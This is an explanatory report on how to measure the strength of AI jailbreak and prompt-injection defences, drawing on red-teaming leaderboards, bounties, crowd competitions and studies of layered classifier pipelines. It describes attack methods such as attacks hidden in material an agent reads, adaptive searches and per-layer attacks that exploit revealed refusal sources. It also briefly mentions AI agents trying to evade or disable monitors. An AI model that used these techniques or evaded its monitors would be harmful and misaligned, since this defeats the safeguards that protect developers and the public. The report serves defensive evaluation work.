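The judge's mistakes affect the table. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand, then blindly rechecked the 84 on which a person and the judge had disagreed. After this review, the judge had wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes (2.9% before the review) and had missed 23.6% of the real successes (28.5% before). Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the measured error but can't raise it, because cases in which the person and the judge made the same mistake aren't rechecked.

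Because the judge misses so many successes, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If the misses were spread evenly over all responses, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. Hundreds of combinations reached 75%, so the misses probably aren't spread evenly. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

The problem is harder to assess for the two models with a zero. The hand-labelled sample came from four earlier or weaker models, and none of its 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success, so nobody knows how often the judge misses a success by a Claude or GPT model. Timm and colleagues see no sign that such errors change the ranking, and they are probably right because the gap is so wide.

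Another limit of the labels is that the people who assigned them were experts in red-teaming, not chemistry or biology. They checked whether an answer was specific and usable in form, but not whether it was true. Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate. Gleave cited one study in which accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%, and a later Anthropic study that found almost no loss in newer models.

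Every attack in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests was fixed in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but its wording was the same whatever the model replied. Gleave said the team excluded adaptive attacks because they cost more and because the leaderboard is meant as a minimum that any model should meet. The tests also used only a plain chat connection, without tools or documents for the model to read. A jailbreak counted even if later monitoring would have closed the attacker's account. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and adds that the team deliberately held some attacks back.

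A model that scores zero for universal jailbreaks can still have a jailbreak that works on a few requests. According to the security company F5 (2026), the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 shortly before the test because of a narrow jailbreak. The leaderboard would not have counted that jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, and FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, so the result describes a version that Anthropic had just strengthened.

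### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the ranking with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with the five kinds of harm. It requires only protections that other developers have already publicly described and used in their own products.

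The standard is designed so that a failure is more informative than a pass. A developer can't easily excuse a failure, because it means the model can be broken with familiar methods that competitors already block. Passing shows only that the model withstood one collection of fixed attacks, and Timm and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't guarantee security. They plan to add adaptive attacks later.

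This makes the standard easier to defend than a definition of "safe enough", which would require agreement about attackers, likely damage and acceptable risk. A buyer could use the standard to rule out the worst products, as the announcement suggests governments do when buying AI. But words such as "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" leave a lot to the judgement of FAR.AI, which also writes the standard, runs the test and publishes the ranking.

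The standard also doesn't test whether a model is too cautious with harmless requests. All 360 goals are harmful, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would do very well on them. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, the product treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. Pairing each attack with a harmless request, as Scale AI does, would reveal this kind of excess caution.

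### Bounties on a single defence

A bounty gives outsiders a reason to keep changing their attacks until one works, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. Anthropic used a bounty and a public demonstration to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it designed to stop universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming.

Total hours don't show how long each person in a crowd worked. A thousand people who spend three hours each produce the same total as three people who spend a thousand hours each, but only the second group has time to develop a difficult attack. Gleave compares universal jailbreaks to undisclosed software flaws, which are valuable as long as their owner uses them quietly. Someone who finds a good jailbreak may prefer to keep it rather than claim the prize. If a bounty ends without a winner, the defence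 may be strong, or someone may have kept a working jailbreak.

Bounty organisers also have to define success precisely, because participants want to be paid. Under Sharma and colleagues' grading instructions, a judge compares each answer with a list of expected topics and checks that it covers a set number of them. The judge also considers technical depth and whether the answer offers concrete steps. An incomplete answer can count if it makes significant progress. FAR.AI later built its marking guides in the same way.

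Anthropic used both a crowd and professional teams to test the successor system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) relied on human red-teamers, with operational support from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties. Three outside teams also attacked versions of the system: AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI. Using professional teams is a sensible response to the weakness of counting hours, because they can commit to a period of sustained work, which a bounty can't guarantee.

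### Two thousand attackers

The large public competition on AI agents tested how well a crowd could attack easier targets. Zou and colleagues ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform belonging to the safety company Gray Swan, and describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, such as a medical records office, and shared $171,800 in prizes. They tried to make each agent break a stated policy, for example by revealing private data. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automatic judge gave them immediate feedback, and human experts at AISI could settle appeals.

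The crowd made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its policies in every kind of task. The published success rate is 12.7% because Zou and colleagues calculated it per user session, in which a participant could try repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. FAR.AI's leaderboard used only a chat connection, so it did not test hidden attacks of this kind.

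The prize money comes to less than $3 per successful attack, which is cheap, but that figure excludes the platform, the model queries and a month of largely unpaid work.

A competition is hard to repeat because its participants learn, but the attacks can be saved and reused. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after people had practised for weeks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. They selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them as a fixed test on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt per task broke between 20% and 60% of the policies, depending on the model. After ten attempts, most models had failed on nearly all of them. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on others.

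This result makes it harder to separate human attacks from automated ones. The 4,700 prompts had become an automated test by then, but the test was very effective because people had recently written the prompts. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the test private and refresh it through further competitions.

The percentages from 2025 no longer describe the best agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports newer prompt injection figures from Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

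### The same defences under three kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues come closest to a direct answer, because they compared fixed, adaptive and human attacks. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

The team chose an adaptive method to suit each defence. Some methods used the model's internal calculations, some trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and some kept and varied the most promising attacks. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely fooled the scoring.

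The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on its user's request when it reads untrusted material. Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time. Adaptive search raised the success rate above 95%, and human participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. People succeeded in every scenario of the human comparison, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

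People clearly beat fixed attacks, but the evidence that they beat adaptive software is weaker. Nasr and colleagues call human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks, and describe automated methods as slow, costly and in need of constant tuning. They point out that the opposite was true for image classifiers, where simple programs broke defences far better than any person could. But they give detailed results for both people and search against only two defences, and both methods broke those easily. The budgets were also unequal, with more than 500 people against one search program, so the comparison can't settle which is the better use of money.

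The study and FAR.AI's leaderboard measure different things. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power and test whether a defence can hold at all. They don't consider a defence robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. FAR.AI measures how few resources a known attack needs to succeed. Which measure matters more depends on the threat model.

The disagreement becomes serious when a fixed test finds nothing. Most of the 12 defences initially held against nearly all weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones. Fixed attacks also had no success against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These products are in a better position than the 12 defences because each has several layers of safeguards, and because the same attacks broke two competitors, so the attacks were not useless. But Gleave said in the interview that FAR.AI's own team can still find a universal jailbreak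 in models of this strength, in on the order of weeks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk that mentions work on GPT-5, Davies reported that his team had succeeded against every frontier model it had tested, though the work had become much harder.

This is the strongest evidence that skilled testers find what fixed automated attacks miss, but it doesn't show that they do so unaided. Gleave described the most powerful approach as one in which a person finds an attack that sometimes works and adaptive software then makes it reliable.

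It also counts against a common way of saving money, which is to bring in experts when automated tests give a worrying result, as in AISI's 2024 tiers. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, but when the tests are of safeguards, a worrying result such as Grok's already proves that the product needs repair, and an expert would mostly find more failures of the same kind. The bakery would learn more by saving its two testers for the version of the assistant that the software can't break.

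## How should the strength of a defence be measured?

Suppose two companies offer the bakery an AI assistant. One advertises that attacks on its product succeed only 2% of the time. The other reports that an expert needed seven hours to break its safeguards. These numbers measure different things, so the bakery can't tell which assistant would protect its recipes better.

| Measure | Example at the bakery | Main weakness |
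|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 2 of 100 attempts yield a recipe | Changes with the number of attempts, the choice of requests and the judge |
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | A skilled tester needs seven hours to find a request that extracts most recipes | Depends on who the tester is and what they already know |
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | The search takes $1,000 in wages, accounts and queries | Depends on the search method, and prices change |
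| Severity of the help obtained | Customers can't tell biscuits baked from the stolen recipe from the real ones | Requires experts or practical trials |

The attack success rate is the most common measure and the easiest to calculate. It works well for comparing products that went through the same test. But against an attacker who can keep trying, the time or money needed for a reliable attack is a better measure, provided the testers also check that the attack gives the attacker useful help.

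### From one attempt to many

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety test results for dozens of AI models. Its test of safeguards against chemical misuse uses both single prompts and longer conversations. In November 2026, the reported "chance of a break within one attempt" was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Real attackers rarely stop after one attempt. The formula used for the bakery's test, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts. For the two models, the results are:

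| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 7% | 25% |
| 20 | 25% | 69% |
| 100 | 76% | over 99% |

Gemini's rate is four times Astra's for a single attempt, but only about a third higher over 100 attempts. A claim that one product is "four times safer" therefore means little unless it states the number of attempts.

Testers must also say what they count as an attempt. In its public competitions, Gray Swan counts every message from a participant. If the bakery counts whole conversations instead, it will record one attempt for a ten-message conversation that Gray Swan would record as ten. Messages in the same conversation build on each other, so counting each one as an attempt breaks the formula's assumption that attempts are independent.

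### Why unequal requests break the formula

The formula also assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose the bakery has 100 secret recipes and tests two assistants, each of which reveals a recipe in 1.4% of attempts on average. The first has a 1.4% chance of revealing any given recipe. The second reveals two of the recipes 70% of the time and never reveals the other 98.

If an attacker makes 20 attempts at each recipe, the first assistant will reveal about 25 recipes and the second will reveal two. The formula predicts 25 for both. When difficulty varies, the formula overestimates how many requests succeed after repeated attempts, because the extra attempts go to requests that have already succeeded or never will. Revealing only two recipes could still be a serious loss if one of them is for the best-selling biscuit.

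The attacker's aim matters too. A rival who would accept any recipe, and picks one at random to target on each attempt, has a 25% chance of getting at least one recipe within 20 attempts with either assistant.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in an experiment on two older Llama models. They varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are and collected 49 responses to each harmful request under each setting. About 20% of single responses were successes, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the answers became more random. Many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working on each attempt, which made at least one success in 49 likely.

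The safest approach is to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly for each type of request, then average the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan test of this kind with 1,810 prompt injection attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours in the test, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

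### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection and none succeeds. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, they can ask which rate would produce 1,000 failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.3%. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true success rate were any higher, a sample with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time. For other sample sizes, the bound is about 3/*n*, so it is about 3% after 100 failures in a row and about 0.03% after 10,000.

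A rate of 0.3% can still mean many working attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 random combinations it tried on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its list of techniques allows more than 100 million combinations. Even if the judge made no mistakes, 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result.

The bound applies only to the collection that the testers sampled from. It doesn't cover the 500 combinations that FAR.AI's expert chose, because that sample wasn't random, and it can't cover a technique missing from the list. A thousand attempts also provide weaker evidence if they are 50 attacks with 20 slightly different wordings each.

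### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical test in which a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. The claim that the new jailbreak is better needs more support than these two rates, because it is about requests and responses outside the test.

They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years. If the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and three for the standard one, no doctor would accept the comparison, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI researchers often make comparisons of this kind, and give two conditions that together are enough to make success rates comparable:

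1. Conceptual coherence: the quantities that the tests try to estimate must be worth comparing. Two tests that define success differently, or allow different numbers of attempts, are estimating different things.
2. Measurement validity: each test must measure its quantity accurately. The requests must represent the harm in question, and the judge must recognise it.

A comparison by Huang and colleagues does not meet the first condition. They reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established attack. But they collected 392 responses to each request with their own attack, picked the most promising one and checked whether it was harmful. The established attack got one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the extra attempts alone could explain much of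 the gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending a smaller Llama 2 model 160 harmful requests, 50 times each, with no jailbreak. At a setting that makes answers more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the published study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate jailbreaks work no better than repeating the request. Researchers who propose a new attack should show that it beats simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

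The same 160 requests also show how a test can fail the second condition. They were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence of how safe a system is, because harmless answers can count as successful attacks.

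A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both face identical requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra system card also describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, including cyber ones, that attacker models wrote specifically to get past earlier GPT models. Older models will do badly on such a set, so a newer model would probably look stronger even if it were just as vulnerable to new attacks.

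OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It also ran adaptive attackers that differed from those in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This is more convincing evidence of progress. Both tests targeted the main model without its production safeguards, so neither measured the strength of the whole product.

Even scores from the same company may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns readers not to compare results from different system cards directly, because its policies, graders and test data change. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection figures, Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%, also within 15 attacks, looks much better than Astra's 8.5%, but the two figures may come from different attacks. The attacks on Astra came from competitions in the first half of 2026, and Gray Swan has since introduced version 2.0 of its benchmark.

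### How the judge's mistakes distort the rate

Judge models make two kinds of mistake: they miss real successes and they count failures as successes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

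Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly. The average reported success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of successes on the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes, while on the second those figures are 90% and 30%. Using the same judge for both systems, or checking only its overall accuracy, therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

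False alarms matter most when the defence is strong. FAR.AI's judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and caught 76.4% of real successes. If 1% of attacks on a product really succeeded, a judge with these error rates would report about 3%, and three out of four apparent successes would be false. Even with a perfect defence, the measured rate would be 2.3%. A rate as low as 1.4% is only credible if the judge makes very few false alarms or people check the apparent successes.

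If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second system in the example, this gives (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 50%, which is correct. But testers need separate error rates for each product and attack method. One research team found that its judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Using an average error rate across models would have made Claude 2.1 look worse than it was.

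### A standard way to build the test

In February 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a jailbreak-testing methodology that addresses several of these problems. It covers single-prompt attacks.

The methodology first classifies attacks by how they manipulate the model. Each attack belongs to exactly one category, so that two laboratories will label it the same way. Testers then choose documented attacks from every category and generate variants using recorded rules that others can follow. They run the harmful requests with and without the attacks, and check the judge's accuracy separately for each family of attacks.

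Running the requests with and without an attack shows how much difference the attack makes. If 6% of requests for recipes succeed without the attack and 9% succeed with it, the attack has added only three percentage points. Both sets of requests need the same number of attempts for this to be fair, as the comparison with simple repetition showed.

MLCommons says this is not yet a benchmark, and it published no ranking of models. The method should make results easier to reproduce and to defend to an auditor. But a test that uses isolated prompts built from known attack mechanisms can't measure how well a product withstands a new kind of attack or a long conversation, or whether its maker closes an attacker's account.

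### Expert time

Testers can record how long a skilled person takes to find a universal jailbreak, instead of counting successful attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. The second system took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well once found.

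A success rate for a fixed set of attacks would not show this difference if the set didn't include the new jailbreak. Measuring time also accounts for what attackers learn as they work, which the formula for repeated attempts leaves out. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

But Davies, who leads this work at the institute, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from a single team that gets better with every product it attacks. The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else had spent finding the publicly known weakness. Any measured time is only an upper limit on how long the fastest attack takes, since another expert might find one sooner.

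The time needed to break a model's safeguards also depends heavily on the kind of request and the developer. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. In another comparison, the team needed about 30 minutes for one company's model and five hours for another's. Reporting a single time for a whole product would hide these differences.

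More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the improvement in resistance to companies' investment in safeguards.

The institute's more recent findings are hard to place on the same scale. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after the institute broke them, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July launch, often within hours.

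The earlier seven hours and the "within hours" reported for GPT-5.6 come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that safeguards had stopped improving. The seven-hour attack targeted biological safeguards, while the GPT-5.6 test targeted cyber safeguards. The GPT-5.6 testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live classifier results, none of which a real attacker would have. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

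Automation makes the time an attack takes harder to interpret as a measure of a defence's strength. In February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, an attack might need less of an expert's time but more computing power.

### Cost

Cost combines wages, accounts, queries and computing power in one number. If finding an attack costs *F*, each attempt costs *c* and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then the expected cost of obtaining *m* harmful answers is

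*F* + *m* × *c* / *p*

The cheapest attack depends on how much the attacker wants. In the earlier bakery example, brute force costs the rival $0.60 per attempt, or about $300 per recipe, with no development cost. The rival could instead pay an expert $150 an hour for seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak that works nine times out of ten. This would cost $1,050 upfront, then about $0.67 per recipe. Brute force is cheaper for a single recipe, but ten recipes would cost about $3,000 by brute force and about $1,057 with the jailbreak.

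The cost of an attack makes very different products easier to compare. In FAR.AI's ranking, for example, costs varied more than a hundredfold. But like time, cost gives only an upper limit on the cheapest attack. If testers spend $5,000 finding a jailbreak, somebody else may still find one for $50.

The effort a developer puts into its own testing is an even poorer guide to a defence's strength. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but the institute's experts still found jailbreaks, often within hours.

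### How useful is the help?

The first three measures usually count an attack as successful once the system gives a sufficiently harmful answer. But the answer may be wrong, or too technical for the attacker to use. The UK AI Security Institute warns that, for these reasons, a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate the real risk.

Testers can measure how much help a jailbreak provides by giving the jailbroken system tasks with checkable results. OpenAI did this with CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally, and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak from the automated search, when the safeguards weren't blocking anything. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability to do these tasks.

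With blocking on, an attacker using the same jailbreak completed 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. These results are more informative than a simple success rate because the attacker succeeds only by completing a whole task, often over hundreds of interactions. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak.

Long tasks can favour the defender. If an attacker has to get past the safeguards separately at each of *m* steps, and succeeds at each with probability *q*, the chance of completing the whole task is *q*ᵐ. Even with a 90% chance per step, an attacker would get through 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. This is one reason OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work on a single task. But the calculation assumes that one failure ends the attack. If the attacker can retry a blocked step without penalty, most of the defender's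 advantage disappears.

The most realistic measure is how much better people perform with an AI's help than without it. In one study, the institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The study didn't test safeguards, but a similar trial could do so by comparing people using a protected system with people using a jailbroken one. Such trials are slow and expensive, so companies usually grade individual findings on simpler severity scales.

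### Borrowing a score from computer security

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards, combines the different kinds of effort an attack takes into one score, its "attack potential". Version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation manual adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment the attack requires. A total of up to 9 is rated basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high and anything above 24 beyond high.

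Suppose an expert spends ten days attacking the bakery's assistant. She has a confidential supplier document that names the assistant's classifiers, and she loses 40 accounts to bans before she finds a universal jailbreak. She then posts the jailbreak online, where a customer with no technical skill copies it.

| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Points | Copying it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
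| Time | Ten days | 2 | A few minutes | 0 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | None | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Document shared only in confidence | 3 | Public post | 0 |
| Opportunity | 40 accounts | 4 | One account | 1 |
| Equipment | Ordinary laptop | 0 | Ordinary laptop | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | | 1 |

Finding the jailbreak required moderate attack potential, but copying it requires almost none. Guidance for smart cards scores the discovery of an attack separately from its later use, and AI testers would need to do the same. If they reported only the 15 points, the bakery would think it was safe from amateurs, even though amateurs could copy the attack once somebody published it.

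Knowledge of the target applies well to AI. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would score few points for time but many for inside knowledge, which the phrase "within hours" leaves out. Expertise applies too, although an amateur with an automated attack tool may now do what once took an expert.

Time matters for AI, but the scale measures it too coarsely. Any attack that takes up to a day scores zero, so the institute's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours would not change this part of the score.

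Opportunity needs a new definition for AI systems. For a smart card, it includes how long the attacker needs access and how many cards the attack uses up. The example treats each closed account as a used-up card, which is reasonable for a hosted product that bans attackers. If anyone can download the model's weights, opportunity should score zero because attackers can't be banned.

The manual's equipment categories fit AI systems worst. They distinguish standard tools from specialised and custom-made ones, but an attacker may need only a laptop and a large budget for rented computing power. A cost in dollars would be a more useful measure.

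The score also leaves out the quality of the result, so a jailbreak that yields half a recipe could get the same 15 points as one that yields the whole book. A Common Criteria certificate covers a fixed version of a product, but an AI company can change its model or classifiers at any time, so the bakery's 15 points would describe only the version that the expert attacked.

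## What do attacks on the whole system reveal that component tests miss?

The expert in the last example attacked the bakery's assistant with every safeguard running. The bakery could instead test each safeguard on its own. Component tests cost less and show which part is weak, but some failures occur only when the parts work together. An attack that beats one part can also fail against the whole product.

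### How component tests work

Testers run a classifier on examples that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, then count the harmful examples it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks (false alarms). Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the product blocks a message. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. To compare several sets of classifiers fairly, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the thresholds until each set refused 15% of the same harmless requests.

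A component test can also mislead when its mix of examples differs from real use. Suppose the bakery tests its input filter on 500 attempts to get a recipe and 500 ordinary questions. The filter blocks 475 of the attempts and 10 of the questions, so 98% of its blocks are correct. Among real customers, perhaps one message in 1,000 is an attempt to get a recipe. In 100,000 messages, the same filter would block 95 of the 100 attempts and about 2,000 ordinary questions, so more than 95% of its blocks would be mistakes.

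The harmless examples also have to be difficult. A filter that never blocks "What time do you open?" may still block "How do I kill the yeast?" Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. The page marks the set as saturated, meaning the set no longer separates the best models well.

To test a model's refusals, testers turn the filters off and send it harmful requests, either directly or wrapped in an attack. These are different tests even when the requests are the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models that received 400 harmful requests directly, while the original HarmBench evaluation wrapped its requests in 16 attack methods and used a different judge. A "HarmBench score" can therefore measure whether a model refuses plain requests or whether it keeps refusing under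 attack, and people could easily confuse the two.

Refusal tests need harmless requests as well, because models that look about equally good on dangerous requests can differ widely on harmless ones. appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard for biology prompts, lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests. The same nine refuse between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of harmless ones. The leaderboard subtracts the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for dangerous ones, which gives Grok 4.20 at least 92 points and Kimi K2.6 at most 9.

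A monitor reviews whole conversations or an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Testers usually evaluate it on recordings of known incidents. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, some of which involve AI agents trying to evade or disable the monitor.

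Recordings include only incidents that somebody noticed, so a monitor can score well on them and still miss everything that earlier monitors missed. The attacker in a recording also can't change tactics when the monitor reacts. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, recommends that red-teamers attack the monitor by trying to finish a harmful task without setting it off.

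### What component tests do better

If testers get the recipe out of the complete product, they know that every layer failed to stop them, but not which failure would be easiest to fix. The input filter may have missed an unusual wording, or the output filter may not detect a recipe written in ounces. Testers can usually find out within hours by running the same attack against each layer separately.

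Component tests are also easy to repeat after each change, as are simple tests that send a fixed set of prompts to a live product. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts, written by specialists, that the organisation now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. A test at launch would have missed this change. But the scores alone can't show whether the developer changed the model, a filter or the policy behind them. Finding out requires testing each part, which only the developer can easily do.

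The strongest argument for component tests is that in a full-system test, outer layers can stop attacks before they reach the inner ones. Suppose the bakery sends 1,000 attacks to its assistant, the input filter blocks 990, and the model refuses the other ten. The product gets a perfect score, but only ten attacks tested the model. Even if those ten were a random sample, a model that fails on a quarter of attacks would have about a 6% chance of refusing all ten. The bakery would therefore know little about how the model would respond if an attacker later found a way past the filter.

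Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together. They add that a second safeguard may bring no benefit if it catches and misses the same harms as the first. Outside testers can rarely check for this overlap in a commercial product, because they can't switch off its safeguards.

### A pipeline that stopped everything, until it didn't

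McKenzie and colleagues, a team from FAR.AI, AISI and the University of Oxford, built a layered defence to measure both the parts and the whole. They put one classifier in front of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and another behind it. Both classifiers were general-purpose Gemma 2 models given written instructions and a few examples. This simple arrangement worked better than ShieldGemma, a specialised safety classifier built from the same base model.

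The team attacked the pipeline with requests that have no plausible innocent use. A judge model scored the responses for harm, and only those with the highest score counted as successes. The attacker got several attempts at each request (40 with the strongest method) and needed only one to succeed.

Three previously published attacks had a 0% success rate. They did not adapt to the target and had not been designed with layered defences in mind. The team then used an attack that targeted each layer in turn, and its best version succeeded on 71% of the requests.

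For that result, the attacker could query the target and see which layer blocked each query. The team also tested an attacker without that access, who developed the attack on a substitute pipeline and then used it on the real one. This succeeded on 33% of requests. The test slightly favored the attacker, because the researchers saved time by checking candidate attacks against the target's individual layers before choosing the best. They argue that an attacker could make the same choice by trying candidates on the complete pipeline, but they didn't test this.

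The 0% result was accurate, but an evaluator who saw three attacks fail completely might have wrongly called the pipeline secure. The pipeline was already strict, particularly as it refused 15% of harmless requests, a rate the researchers themselves considered impractical for most products. Before giving much weight to a result of zero, evaluators should try at least one attack designed for the particular combination of layers under test.

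The study also shows why testers shouldn't choose their attacks by trying them on the bare model. The strongest of the earlier attacks did better there than the layered attack, but against the whole pipeline it succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 71% for the layered attack. A team that kept only the best attack on the bare model would have discarded the layered one.

Success against each layer separately didn't guarantee success against all of them together. The team built four versions of the layered attack from parts that had each worked individually, but the versions differed considerably in how well they worked end to end. The parts sometimes interfered with each other, for example by making the model's answer less relevant to the question. Component results alone would have overestimated the weaker versions.

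Some weaknesses belong to no single component. For example, a product may reveal which layer blocked a request, and that information made the stronger attack possible. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's interface disclosed the layer outright and that an attacker could infer it for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike. Testing a filter's accuracy would not have uncovered this weakness, because a product can reveal which layer blocked a request even when the filter works perfectly.

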